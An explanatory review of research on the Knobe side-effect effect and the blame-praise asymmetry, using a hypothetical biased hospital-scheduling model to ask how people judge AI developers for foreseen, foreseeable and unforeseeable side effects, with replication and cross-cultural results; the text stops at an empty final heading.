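# How people assign blame and credit to AI developers for unintended side effects

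## Side effects, foresight, blame and credit

A side effect is a harmful or helpful result of an action that was not the action's goal. People tend to call a harmful side effect intentional and blame the person who caused it, but to deny that a matching helpful one was intentional and give little praise for it. The philosopher Joshua Knobe made the pattern famous in 2003 with a story about a company chairman who approves a profitable plan knowing how it will affect the environment. Psychologists call the difference in judgments of intention the side-effect effect, or Knobe effect. The blame-praise asymmetry is a separate pattern in which people give more blame for a harmful result than praise for a matching helpful one.

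AI developers (the people or companies that build AI systems) cause both harmful and helpful side effects, often without foreseeing them. Knobe's chairman did foresee the side effects of his decision, so whether people judge a developer as they judge him may depend on what the developer knew. A single hypothetical case can illustrate the possibilities.

### The hospital scheduling case

A software company builds a model to cut costs by booking hospital appointments more efficiently. Missed appointments leave staff idle, so the model estimates how likely each patient is to miss theirs and double-books a slot when one of the two patients probably won't come. If both come, one has to wait, and the delay often runs into the next slot.

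Some of the patients travel by bus from outlying villages. In one version of the story, the model rates them as unreliable and puts them in double-booked slots, and their average wait grows by twenty minutes. In the other, it rates them as reliable and keeps them out of those slots, and their average wait shrinks by twenty minutes. The hospital saves the same amount of money in both versions.

The harmful version resembles a real case. *Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2021) describes clinics that use machine learning to find the patients most likely to miss appointments and then schedule them into overbooked slots or the slots right after. The researchers started from a large specialty clinic where Black patients had a higher no-show probability than other patients. *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling*, which covers the same work,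 reports that this way of scheduling produced a racial gap in waiting times, and that the researchers could close the gap at no significant extra cost by making a smaller gap one of the scheduler's objectives. A developer who looked for the problem could therefore have found and fixed it.

In the invented case, the change in waiting time is a side effect because the savings come from full slots. The company's managers would be just as content if the village patients waited as long as before. The case has six versions, because the managers' knowledge before release can vary in three ways and the side effect can either harm or help the patients.

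| What the developer knew | Harm: village patients wait 20 minutes longer | Help: village patients wait 20 minutes less |
|---|---|---|
| **Foreseen** | Engineers see the longer waits in a trial run. The company releases the model anyway, for the savings. | Engineers see the shorter waits in a trial run. The company releases the model for the savings alone. |
| **Unforeseen but foreseeable** | Nobody compares waits between groups of patients. A routine check would have revealed the increase. | Nobody compares waits between groups of patients. A routine check would have revealed the decrease. |
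| **Unforeseeable** | The company makes every reasonable check and finds nothing. Later a records supplier recodes village addresses without notice, and the model starts to rate these patients as unreliable. | The company makes every reasonable check and finds nothing. Later a records supplier recodes village addresses without notice, and the model starts to rate these patients as reliable. |

A foreseen side effect is one that the agent knew would or might occur, and accepted. For example, if engineers see a one-in-three chance of longer waits and go ahead, any longer waits that result are foreseen. An unforeseen but foreseeable side effect is one that the agent did not expect but could have discovered with reasonable care. An unforeseeable side effect is one that reasonable care would not have revealed in advance.

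The distinction between the two lower rows depends on what people consider reasonable care. A critic could say that suppliers constantly change their codes and that a careful company keeps monitoring waiting times after release, which would make the harm in the bottom row foreseeable. The distinction is even harder to draw for new technology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes a programmer who released an early computer worm, a program that copies itself, which spread much faster than he had expected. Nobody would accept that excuse today, but it is less clear that he was negligent at a time when hardly anyone had experience with worms.

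### Intention, knowledge and blame

The hospital case raises three separate questions: did the company change the waits intentionally, did it know that it would, and how much blame or praise does it deserve? People often confuse these questions because the answers tend to go together in everyday life, but in this case they don't.

In both columns of the top row, the company is described as knowing what would happen. Whether it acted intentionally depends on what the word means. In one ordinary sense, doing something intentionally means trying to do it, and the company was trying to cause neither the longer waits nor the shorter ones. In a looser sense, going ahead with full knowledge is enough. Either sense gives the same answer for both outcomes, so it is puzzling when people judge them differently. In the lower rows the company did not know, so it would be odd to call the result intentional,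 though people could still blame the company for it.

Malle (2021) argues in *Moral Judgments* that blame for an unintended harm depends on whether the agent could have prevented it and had an obligation to do so. "Could have" covers both foresight and the practical power to change the outcome. Both conditions seem to be met for the unforeseen but foreseeable harm, since a company selling to hospitals has a duty to check who waits longer. The unforeseeable harm fails the first condition because nobody could have known about it.

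Malle also separates blame from three similar judgments. People can judge an event bad, such as a longer wait, whoever caused it. They can judge an act forbidden, such as releasing an untested model. They can also call an act "morally wrong", but they do so almost only when it was intentional. Blame is directed at a person or company and can take into account the act, the state of mind behind it and the outcome, so "How wrong was this?" and "How much blame does the company deserve?" measure different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) lists beliefs, emotions, rebukes and sanctions among the responses that blaming may involve, but most experiments record only a rating.

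In *A Theory of Moral Praise*, Anderson, Crockett and Pizarro (2020) treat moral praise as the judgment that someone's good conduct went beyond ordinary duty, distinct from praise for achievement, such as good marks or a fast race. Only moral praise is a counterpart to blame, and a person who says that the developers "deserve credit" for shorter waits may instead be admiring clever engineering.

*Asymmetric morality* (Guglielmo and Malle, 2019) points out that law and everyday speech distinguish harm done knowingly, recklessly or negligently, but have no such set of terms for good deeds. Nobody says that a company negligently shortened a queue, even though the company in the middle row of the table was equally careless in both columns and was just luckier in the helpful one. This imbalance fits the principle that praise requires intent and blame does not, which philosophers widely accept,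 according to *Moral Bookkeeping* (Douven, Hindriks and Wenmackers). On that principle, it is not a mistake to blame the company for foreseen harm while withholding praise for foreseen help. However, the principle doesn't justify calling the harm intentional and the help unintentional.

### Cause, liability and the parties

Malle notes that "responsible" can mean having caused something, having a duty, being able to make moral decisions, or deserving blame, and that moral psychologists have largely stopped using it as a measure because of this ambiguity. Causing something is the weakest of these senses. The company's model contributed to the changed waits in all six cases, but this doesn't establish whether the company deserves blame.

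Moral responsibility requires more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing lists three conditions that most accounts share: the person must have contributed to the outcome, been able to know and consider the possible consequences, and acted freely. The rows of the table differ on the knowledge condition. The freedom condition is seldom in doubt for a company, though it may be for a junior engineer ordered to ship a product. Someone who meets the conditions has what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* calls "accountability, or eligibility for praise or blame".

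Legal liability determines who must pay or face a penalty. Suppose one village patient's illness worsens during the longer wait. Under a negligence rule, the company would owe compensation only if it had failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it could owe compensation however careful it had been, even for unforeseeable harm for which nobody morally blames it. People may also blame a company for knowingly lengthening waits when no law gives patients a claim. Liability has no counterpart for helpful side effects, so a patient who gets home twenty minutes early owes the developer nothing.

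The developer is rarely the only candidate for blame. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system into service, and it may have decided how many slots to double-book. A hospital that built its own model would be both developer and deployer. The user is the clerk who confirms the bookings and could override them. An angry patient may also blame the AI system itself, whether or not a machine can deserve blame. Philosophers use the term "problem of many hands" for cases where many people each contributed a little to the harm. Some use "responsibility gap" for cases where an autonomous system caused the harm and no person seems fairly to blame.

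### How vignette studies work

Most of what psychologists know about these judgments comes from vignettes, short invented stories that participants read and judge. To study the hospital case, a researcher would write two versions, identical except that the village patients wait "longer" in one and "less" in the other, and randomly assign each participant to read one. Participants would then answer the same questions about whether the company changed the waits intentionally and how much blame or praise it deserves. If the average answers differ by more than chance would explain, the difference can be attributed to the changed word, because nothing else differed systematically between the groups. Aguinis and Bradley (2014), in *Best Practice Recommendations for Designing and Implementing Experimental Vignette Methodology Studies*, name this control over causes as the method's main strength.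 Vignettes also let researchers study situations they could not ethically create, such as longer waits for real patients.

A researcher can give each participant one version of the story and compare groups (a between-person design), or give the same participants both versions and compare each person's two answers (a within-person design). The within-person design is more efficient because someone who judges harshly does so both times, so the harshness cancels out when their answers are compared. But Greenwald (1976), in *Within-Subjects Designs*, lists practice, sensitisation and carry-over from one question to the next as the usual complaints against it. A reader who has just called the longer waits intentional may guess what the study is about when the shorter waits appear, and answer to look consistent. Separate groups avoid that problem, but each reader then has nothing to compare the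 story with.

Vignettes are also simpler than real cases. Aguinis and Bradley report the criticism that vignette studies show how people can judge, but not how they do judge outside the study. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) add in *Mental states* that most experiments on moral judgment use simple, easily interpreted material, while in real wrongdoing it is often unclear what the wrongdoer was thinking. A vignette can state that the engineers knew about a side effect, but in a real dispute people would have to work out from test logs and emails whether they did.

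The classic side-effect experiments cover only the top row of the table. The chairman knows what will happen and goes ahead, like the company whose engineers saw the trial run. The experiments don't test how people judge an agent who failed to check, or one who checked and found nothing. Those agents make up the four cases in the lower rows, where many of the side effects of AI belong.

### Why blame and praise are hard to compare

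A claim that developers get more blame than credit assumes that the two amounts can be compared. Researchers try to compare them in two main ways, and Guglielmo and Malle used both. One is a pair of unipolar scales, which run from zero to a maximum. Theirs measured blame for bad acts from 0 ("none at all") to 7 ("maximum possible") and praise for good acts from 0 to 7. The other is a single bipolar scale, from −5 for a lot of blame to +5 for a lot of praise. *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality* distinguishes the two types by the neutral midpoint, which only bipolar scales have.

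With separate scales, a blame rating of 4 need not match a praise rating of 4, because a reader may measure the company's blame against fraud and murder, and its praise against giving a stranger a kidney. A single scale assumes that blame and praise are opposite ends of one thing, with steps of equal size on both sides. It also gives a reader no way to say that the company was careless and did some good. Tan, Anderson and Basu found that the same difference in size between two acts changed judgments of moral responsibility more when the acts were good than when they were bad, which gives some reason to doubt that the steps are equal. The wording of a scale can cause difficulty as well. Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference* that speakers sometimes use positive moral terms for conduct that doesn't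 impress them, so a mild "good" may mean little more than "acceptable".

Using separate groups makes all this worse, because each story brings its own standard of comparison to mind. *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2019) showed this with bare numbers. One group rated how large −2 is and another rated 2, and −2 was rated larger, presumably because it made people think of other negative numbers. (The same researchers showed that an older, more famous example, in which 9 was rated larger than 221, was an artefact of its 1-to-10 scale.) Moral ratings can be distorted in the same way. *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime* (2026) produced the ranking in its title on ordinary labelled scales.

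That absurdity disappeared when the researchers switched to magnitude estimation, in which participants judge each act against a stated benchmark. For the hospital case, a researcher might assign 10 units of blame to a doctor who forgets an appointment, then ask how many the company deserves. This would put different harms on the same scale. Praise would need its own benchmark, though, and researchers still wouldn't know how units of praise compare with units of blame.

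The good and bad outcomes also need to be matched in strength. Losing twenty minutes may well feel worse than saving twenty feels good, and in that case heavier blame would not be a sign of bias. Guglielmo and Malle therefore had people rate how negative or positive various acts were, then paired acts with equal scores. Burning down one's house for the insurance money scored −4.53, and paying a month's rent for a family facing eviction scored +4.53. This is a sensible precaution, but because it uses a bipolar scale, it also assumes that steps on the negative and positive sides are equal.

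Comparisons within one column avoid most of these problems. A researcher can directly compare blame for foreseen harm with blame for unforeseeable harm. Comparing answers about intention between the harmful and helpful stories is also more reliable, because readers of both stories answer the same question on the same scale.

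## The side-effect experiment and its replications

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a side effect can be intentional. In 1997 Joshua Knobe and Bertram Malle concluded from experiments that ordinary people call an effect intentional only when the person who caused it was trying to. In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* (2003), Knobe called that conclusion too hasty. He suspected that people's answers depend on whether the side effect is good or bad, and tested this on people in a Manhattan park.

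### The chairman and the lieutenant

Knobe randomly gave each of 78 people one of two stories. In the harm story, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new program will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies, "I don't care at all about harming the environment," and adds that he just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the program, and the environment is harmed. The help story is the same except that "harm" becomes "help" and the vice-president's "but" becomes "and".

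Each reader rated how much blame or praise the chairman deserved, from 0 to 6, and said whether he had harmed or helped the environment intentionally. Of those who read the harm story, 82% said he had harmed it intentionally, while only 23% of those who read the help story said he had helped it intentionally. If the story made no difference, a gap this large would appear in fewer than one in a thousand experiments.

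People might have special feelings about companies and pollution, so Knobe also tested a military story on 42 people in a park. A lieutenant sends a squad to the top of a hill, saying that he cares only about taking the hill, not about what happens to the soldiers. In one version, the order moves them into the enemy's line of fire, and some of them die. In the other, it moves them out of the line of fire and saves them. Of those who read the first version, 77% said that the lieutenant had intentionally put the soldiers in danger. Of those who read the second, 30% said that he had intentionally taken them out of it. The gap is smaller than for the chairman (47 percentage points against 59), but with so few readers that difference could easily be due to chance.

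Knobe reported the blame and praise ratings for the two experiments together. On average, participants gave the harmful chairman and lieutenant 4.8 points of blame and the helpful ones 1.4 points of praise. The ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with the answers about intention, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Knobe took this as a clue that people may call the harm intentional because they are ready to blame someone for it.

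The correlation only weakly supports that idea. People who read a harm story tended to give high ratings and to answer "intentional", and people who read a help story tended to do neither. Pooling the two groups would therefore produce a correlation even if ratings and answers were unrelated among readers of the same story. Judging that the chairman acted intentionally could also lead people to blame him more, rather than the reverse. Researchers largely agree that the effect exists, but they have since proposed several rival explanations for it.

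### Repeating the experiment

*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) retested 28 well-known psychology findings with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. Only about half of the findings held up, including the one from the chairman experiment.

In this version, 7,982 people read one of the chairman stories and rated how intentionally he had acted on a seven-point scale, whereas Knobe had asked for a yes or no answer. The average rating was 5.34 when the side effect was harmful and 2.17 when it was helpful.

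Researchers often compare results from different scales using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread around their average). Here the averages were 3.17 points apart and the standard deviation was about 1.8, so d was about 1.75. If the answers followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the harm story would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the help story about nine times out of ten. By convention, a d of 0.8 or more is large, and the median d in *Many Labs 2* was 0.15.

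Klein and colleagues put Knobe's original result at 1.45 on the same measure. The higher new estimate is not good evidence that the effect has grown since 2003, because the original sample was so small that its 95% confidence interval, from 0.79 to 2.77, contains the entire new interval, from 1.70 to 1.80. About 95% of the replication samples showed a statistically significant difference in the expected direction, and none showed a significant difference in the opposite direction. Other researchers, however, have reported failed replications and even reversals in non-Western samples.

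Blame exceeded praise by an even wider margin, with averages of 6.03 and 2.54 on scales from 1 to 7 (d = 2.42). Knobe's scales ran from 0 to 6, so the new averages are equivalent to 5.03 and 1.54 on his scales, close to his 4.8 and 1.4.

A second project tested findings in experimental philosophy, which uses surveys and experiments to study philosophical questions. In *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy* (Cova, Strickland and colleagues, 2018), 20 research teams in eight countries repeated a representative sample of 40 studies published between 2003 and 2015. About 70% replicated. FORRT, an open-science group, lists the chairman experiment among the successes on its replication atlas page for Knobe's paper, *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*. Knobe was one of the project's many authors, so this check is a little less independent than *Many Labs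 2*.

### A random sample of Germany

Most participants in these experiments are people who are easy to reach, such as students, online volunteers or park visitors, and they may judge differently from the wider population. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, avoided this problem by adding the chairman stories to the 2023 round of a long-running German survey that randomly samples people from private households. They analysed answers from 2,295 people, of whom 1,152 had read the harm story and 1,143 the help story.

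The researchers shortened the story to fit the survey. An executive suggests a business idea that would raise profits but harm (or help) the environment, the chairman gives the same reply as in the original story, and the prediction comes true. Respondents first rated blame or praise from 1 to 6, then answered yes or no to the question about intention.

In the harm group, 90.5% said that the chairman had acted intentionally, compared with 7.5% in the help group. The gap is 83 percentage points (95% confidence interval 80.6 to 85.2). In Knobe's experiment, the gap was 59 points (82% versus 23%). Most of the 24-point increase comes from the help story, where the share answering "intentional" fell by more than 15 points, while in the harm story it rose by less than 9.

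Chance probably doesn't explain all of the increase. If 39 people read each of Knobe's stories, the margin of error on his 59-point gap is about 18 points, which still leaves the gap below 80. But the two experiments also differed in language, country, wording, year and recruitment method, and nobody can say how much each difference contributed. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues compared their results with earlier studies of the same story and found that none had recorded a higher share of people calling the harm intentional, and only one had recorded a lower share for the help. They noted that many of the earlier estimates were too imprecise to rule out the German percentages.

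Average blame was 5.18 and average praise was 2.44. The sample was large enough to compare people who read the same story but disagreed about whether the side effect was intentional, which avoids the weakness in Knobe's correlation. Within each story, people who saw the side effect as intentional gave about 1.6 more points of blame or praise. Blame averaged 5.34 among those who called the harm intentional and 3.70 among those who denied it. Praise averaged 3.90 among those who called the help intentional and 2.32 among those who denied it.

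Blame exceeded praise even among people who gave the same answer about intention. The difference was about 1.4 points both for those who called the side effect intentional and for those who did not, roughly half the overall difference of 2.74. This suggests that the blame-praise asymmetry is partly separate from the side-effect effect, and that people would blame the chairman more than they praise him even if they judged his intentions alike. It is not proof, because respondents' own answers determined which group they were in. Two of the groups were also small, since only 110 people said the harm was not intentional and 86 said the help was intentional.

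### Who shows the effect most strongly

Schmidt-Petri and colleagues also looked for differences between kinds of respondent. The table gives their estimates, adjusted for the other characteristics they measured, such as age, education and income. A positive number in the last column means a stronger side-effect effect.

| Respondents, and the group they are compared with | Calling the harm intentional (percentage points) | Calling the help intentional (percentage points) | Change in the gap (percentage points) |
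|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | +2.5 | −2.2 | +4.7 |
| First-generation immigrants, compared with natives | −9.6 | +10.7 | −20.3 |
| Second-generation immigrants, compared with natives | +1.3 | −1.7 | +3.0 |
| Managers, compared with non-managers | +4.6 | −6.0 | +10.7 |
| Members of a religious community, compared with non-members | −5.3 | +1.8 | −7.1 |
| People with children under nine at home, compared with people with none | −1.4 | +11.6 | −13.0 |

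The largest difference was among people who had moved to Germany. Most of them still showed the effect, but it was about 20 points weaker than among natives, and they blamed the harmful chairman about half a point less. The children of immigrants answered much as natives did. The researchers suggest that moral norms or language skills may change as people settle in a country, though the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

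Managers were more likely than other respondents to say that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, and less likely to say that he had helped it intentionally. Their ratings of blame and praise, however, did not differ reliably from those of other respondents. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues think managers may find it easier to see the decision from the chairman's point of view.

The gender difference in answers about intention is less certain. It reached only the weakest of the three levels of statistical significance reported, and it disappeared, as did the difference for religious respondents, when the researchers simplified the model to keep only the strongest predictors. Women blamed the harmful chairman about a quarter of a point more than men did, and this difference remained in the simpler model. They did not praise the helpful chairman more than men did.

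The researchers had no strong predictions about any of these groups and did not correct for testing so many at once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. They describe the results as hypotheses for other studies to test. Respondents' personal characteristics, even combined, explain very little about their answers. Almost everything the researchers could predict about an answer came from which of the two stories the respondent had read.

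### When the decision-maker is a company

Knobe's participants judged one man, but AI developers are usually companies. People might be reluctant to say that a company intended something, or find it harder to be angry with a company than with a person. *The Group Knobe Effect* (Michael and Szigeti, 2018) tested this in a series of online experiments that replaced the chairman with a group.

The first experiment used a board of directors that hears about the side effect and gives the chairman's reply in the plural, "We don't care at all." One group of participants answered the question about intention and another rated blame or praise. The groups were separate because, in the usual design, people who have just blamed the chairman may call the harm intentional to justify their rating. Both asymmetries still appeared. Every participant who rated blame put the board in the upper half of the scale,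 while more than half of those who rated praise put it at the midpoint or lower.

The table gives average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 8, for this version and the later ones. In the versions without blame and praise ratings, participants were asked only about intention.

| Version of the story | Participants | Intentional harm | Intentional help | Blame | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board that says it doesn't care | 65 for intention, 75 for blame or praise | 7.48 | 1.29 | 7.23 | 3.45 |
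| Board whose members all opposed the program | 102 | 6.94 | 3.81 | – | – |
| Board with three named members, who either supported or opposed the program | 411 | 7.01 | 4.61 | 7.54 | 4.86 |
| Board whose decision a named chairman announces | 103 | 7.10 | 4.38 | – | – |
| Company called ACME Inc. | 206 | 6.79 | 4.10 | 7.05 | 4.11 |

People blamed the group more than they praised it in all three versions that measured both, as they did with individuals. Michael and Szigeti caution that their numbers can't be compared statistically with Knobe's, so the experiments don't show whether people judge a company more or less harshly than a person who does the same thing.

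The middle three versions test whether people who say they blame a board are really blaming the individuals who sit on it. If so, blame for the board should fall when those individuals opposed the program. In the experiment with 411 participants, three named members either supported the program or opposed it but had to follow a decision procedure that ignored their personal views. Participants held the members less responsible when they had dissented. The average rating, taking blame and praise together, was 5.22 for dissenters and 5.92 for supporters. The board's rating was nearly the same in both cases (6.22 and 6.19). By analogy, engineers who object to a harmful product might reduce the blame they receive personally without reducing their company's.

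The ACME story is the closest of these to an AI developer's situation. The company has data suggesting that its program will raise profits and will also harm or help the environment, and it goes ahead "in the interest of maximizing profits". No individual appears in the story, and nobody says they don't care. Even so, 87% of participants rated the harm as intentional, compared with 44% for the help.

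That 44% is much higher than the roughly 21% for the board that declared its indifference. In every version without the "don't care" line, ratings of intentional harm stay close to 7, while ratings of intentional help rise from 1.29 to around 4. This is probably because readers who aren't told otherwise can suppose that the company was glad to help the environment as well as make money. But Michael and Szigeti also changed other details, so their experiments can't isolate the effect of that line. If the line does matter this much, the very large gaps in the chairman experiments may exaggerate the difference people would see between the harms and benefits caused by an ordinary company.

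### What the chairman knows

All these experiments concern foreseen side effects. In a 2004 follow-up paper, *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations*, Knobe defines a side effect as something the person "knows" the behaviour will bring about, so a harm that nobody predicted would not count as one. ACME's data only "suggested" what would happen, but the company went ahead despite this warning.

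Deleting the vice-president's warning from the chairman story wouldn't make it a clean test of unforeseen side effects. The chairman's remark that he doesn't care about the environment is a reply to that warning, so it would have to go too, and it is the clearest sign of his attitude. If readers then blamed him less, a researcher couldn't tell whether the cause was his ignorance or the missing remark.

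The German respondents who denied that the harm was intentional still gave an average of 3.70 points of blame out of 6. But they were judging a man who knew what would happen and approved the plan anyway, so we can't tell from their ratings how much they would have blamed him if he hadn't known, or how much people blame developers who cause harm by accident.

The experiments also don't show whether the blame-praise asymmetry would be larger or smaller for a developer who didn't know about the side effect. Praise for the helpful chairman in Germany averaged 2.44 on a scale that starts at 1, so ignorance could lower it by at most 1.44 points. Blame averaged 5.18 and could fall by as much as 4.18. If people excuse a developer who had no way of knowing, blame could drop almost to the level of praise, and the asymmetry would nearly disappear. If they think the developer should have checked, blame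 could stay high while praise falls close to 1, and the asymmetry would be at least as large as before.

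## Results from different cultures

Researchers have replicated the result of the chairman experiment in most of the countries where they have tried. The exceptions come mainly from Samoa, Vanuatu, India and Iran, and some are much better supported than others. In the Samoan, Vanuatuan and Indian experiments, as in Knobe's, the decision-maker foresees the side effect. Research on accidents in small-scale societies provides some evidence about harm that nobody foresaw, but it doesn't cover helpful side effects.

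### Villages, cities and a coffee plantation

In *Variations in judgments of intentional action and moral evaluation across eight cultures*, Robbins, Shepard and Rochat (2017) gave a farming version of the story to 348 people in nine groups. A subordinate suggests an agricultural policy that would raise the community's profits and also damage or improve the local environment, depending on the version. The leader responds as Knobe's chairman did. For participants in the United States, Mexico, South Korea and Honduras, the leader was a CEO, and for those in Samoa, Vanuatu and Costa Rica, the village High Chief. Participants answered Knobe's questions, again rating blame and praise from 0 to 6.

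Half the participants read one story and half read both. To compare all nine groups, the researchers used only each person's answers to the first story.

| Group | People | Which side effect people more often called intentional | Blame compared with praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, public places | 60 | Harm | More blame |
| Atlanta, students | 25 | Harm | More blame |
| Seoul, public places | 34 | Harm | More blame |
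| Mexican workers on a coffee plantation | 16 | Harm | More blame |
| Guatemalan migrants on a coffee plantation in Mexico | 17 | Harm (tendency only) | No clear difference |
| Honduras, employees of a Korean-owned company | 35 | Harm (tendency only) | No clear difference |
| Costa Rica, Bribri village | 21 | Harm (tendency only) | More blame |
| Samoa, village | 73 | Help | Slightly more praise, not significant |
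| Vanuatu, village | 67 | Help (tendency only) | Slightly more praise, not significant |

Six of the nine groups had 35 people or fewer, divided between two stories. In Costa Rica, nine people read the harm story and twelve read the help story, and in each plantation group only about eight people read each story first. Where the researchers found no clear difference, they may have had too few people to detect one. Each group also came from one or two places, so the Samoan sample of villagers from a community of about 500 can't represent Samoa as a whole.

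The people who read both stories provide a second test of the reversal. In Samoa, 37 of 73 gave different answers about intention for the two stories, with 27 calling only the help intentional and 10 calling only the harm intentional. In Vanuatu, 28 people gave different answers, and they split 18 to 10 in the same direction. Robbins and colleagues report both majorities as statistically significant, but chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 18 to 10 nearly one time in five. The evidence for a reversal in answers about intention is therefore fairly convincing for the Samoan village and weak for the one in Vanuatu.

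Even in Samoa, only 27 of 73 people individually showed the reversed pattern. Most of those who gave the same answer for both effects probably called them intentional, since about nine in ten of the villagers who later joined a follow-up had said the chief helped on purpose.

The blame and praise ratings only partly match the answers about intention. In Costa Rica, people clearly blamed the harmful chief more than they praised the helpful one, although the difference in their answers about intention was only a tendency. When the researchers compared the two ratings each person gave, they found significantly more blame than praise among the Guatemalan workers, and significantly more praise than blame in both Samoa and Vanuatu. The evidence from Vanuatu is therefore stronger for praise than for intention.

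Blame was also less closely related to judging the harm intentional in the South Pacific than in New York. The correlation was 0.66 among New Yorkers who read the harm story, but about 0.25 in Samoa and Vanuatu, too low to distinguish from zero. The correlation between intention and praise varied less, at 0.34 in New York, 0.33 in Samoa and 0.53 in Vanuatu.

### Does the leader's status explain the reversal?

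Robbins and colleagues first checked whether the words "High Chief" had changed people's answers by giving the village version to 56 American students. 82% called the harm intentional, compared with 14% for the help. Average blame was 5.0 and average praise was 2.6. So the title alone doesn't cause the reversal, although American students don't live under a chief and may feel no deference towards one.

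The researchers then asked 61 of the villagers in Samoa and Vanuatu to judge a commoner who made the same decision. In the help story, the unusually high share who saw the act as intentional fell from 92% for the chief to 42% for the commoner in Samoa, and from 89% to 56% in Vanuatu. In the harm story, status made no reliable difference.

The effect of status on blame is less clear, because Robbins and colleagues give two different averages for blame of the harmful commoner, 5.08 and 3.95. If 5.08 is correct, villagers blamed the harmful commoner much more than the harmful chief (3.84) and slightly more than they praised the helpful commoner (4.81), which fits the usual pattern of more blame than praise. If 3.95 is correct, they blamed the commoner and the chief almost equally, and still praised commoners more than they blamed them. Praise for the chief averaged 5.04, slightly above praise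 for the commoner.

In a final experiment, 60 American students read about a co-worker instead of a CEO. Counting only the first story each student read, about 52% said the co-worker had harmed the environment intentionally, compared with 92% of the earlier Atlanta students who judged a CEO. Only 12 Atlanta students judged the harmful CEO, so the size of this drop is uncertain. There was no reliable drop in blame. By analogy, the public might blame a junior engineer for harming users even if they hesitate to call the harm intentional.

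Robbins and colleagues suggest that the villagers defer to authority and that blaming a chief has more serious consequences for them than blaming a CEO has for Americans. They also mention that leaders in Samoa and Vanuatu gain prestige through gifts and reciprocity. The villagers may also have thought they benefited from the chief's policy. None of these explanations accounts for the Costa Rican village, which also has a chief but showed no reversal. However, only 21 people took part there, so the result is weak evidence against them. On an earlier field trip, the researchers had tested more than a hundred people in the same South Pacific locations and found the same tendency to praise the chief more than blame him, but they had forgotten to include the question about intention.

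### Two different results from Indians

Knobe and Burra (2006), in *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action*, tested the chairman story in Hindi because the Hindi word for "intentionally", *jaan-bujhkar*, comes from *jaan*, "to know". If Hindi speakers used the word for anything done with knowledge, they would apply it equally to harm and help, since the chairman knows about both.

The researchers recruited 61 Hindi speakers at events held by South Asian student groups at Princeton and Yale. They asked 41 of them whether the chairman had acted intentionally (*jaan-bujhkar*). Among those who read the harm story, 75% said that he had, and 90% said that he deserved blame. Among those who read the help story, 14% said that he had acted intentionally, and 24% said that he deserved praise. The other 20 participants were asked whether he knew what would happen, and most said that he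 did in both the harm story (80%) and the help story (90%). The difference in answers about intention therefore doesn't seem to come from a belief that the helpful chairman knew less.

*Intentional Sin and Accidental Virtue* (Clark, Bauman and colleagues, 2017) reports a different result from four experiments comparing Indians with Americans. Both groups gave similar answers about harmful side effects, but Indians were more likely to call helpful ones intentional. In a summary of the work, Clark reports that roughly 80–85% of people in both countries said the company chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and that Indians were about five times as likely as Americans to say he intended to help it. The pattern was similar for a decision that led a company to hire or fire 50 people. It did not appear for neutral side effects, such as a new company logo or moving team meetings from Tuesday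 to Wednesday, so Indians were not just more likely to call any side effect intentional.

Robbins and colleagues describe these results as a reversal, with help judged more intentional than harm. Clark's rounded figures are too rough to confirm this. If 15% of Americans called the help intentional, the Indian figure would be five times that, or 75%, slightly below the figure for harm. If 18% did, it would be 90%, slightly above. Either way, the usual large gap nearly disappeared or reversed among the Indian participants.

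Clark and colleagues attribute the difference to beliefs about moral duty. People in both countries think harming others is wrong, but Indians are more likely to see helping as an obligation. In the experiments, Indians' answers about intention were associated with a stronger wish to praise and, in one experiment, with greater religious devotion among Hindus. The finding about praise fits poorly with Anderson, Crockett and Pizarro's theory that people praise conduct for going beyond duty, because that theory would predict less praise where helping is a duty.

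The two sets of results may differ because of where the participants lived. Knobe and Burra's students attended American universities and may have shared American ideas about helping. Migration was also linked to different answers in the German survey. But the Indian experiments differed in their samples and methods as well, so migration is only one possible explanation.

### The Iranian study

Rasouli Manesh, in *Examining the replicability of the Knobe effect*, reports no asymmetry between harmful and helpful side effects among 416 Iranian university students. The study used eight scenarios with harmful side effects and eight with helpful ones, and 26 students read each scenario.

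The reported statistics don't establish that students called harm intentional more often than help. Rasouli Manesh gives one chi-square value for the harm scenarios (106.87) and another for the help scenarios (39.45). A chi-square test checks whether answers are distributed differently from what chance would produce. A test on the harm scenarios alone might show that students leaned towards one answer, or that some harm scenarios drew different answers from others. Comparing harm with help requires putting both kinds of scenario into the same test. Two separate tests could both give significant results whether students called harm intentional much more often than help, less often or equally often.

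In total, 208 students read a harm scenario and 208 read a help scenario, which would usually be enough to detect a gap of about 15 percentage points. If the scenarios formed matched pairs, 26 readers for each would almost always be enough to detect a gap as large as Knobe's, though not a modest one. However, without a group from another country reading the same scenarios, a missing effect could be due to the scenarios rather than Iranian culture. The reported result also concerns only intention, so it gives no evidence about blame and praise.

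Many Labs 2 leaves open how much culture matters. Klein and colleagues found little difference between samples from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies and samples from elsewhere, but that comparison covered all of the project's findings, not the chairman experiment alone. *A Problem in Theory and More*, a re-analysis of the project, also describes simulations in which a study with this design had very little chance of detecting cultural influences.

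### Blame for accidents

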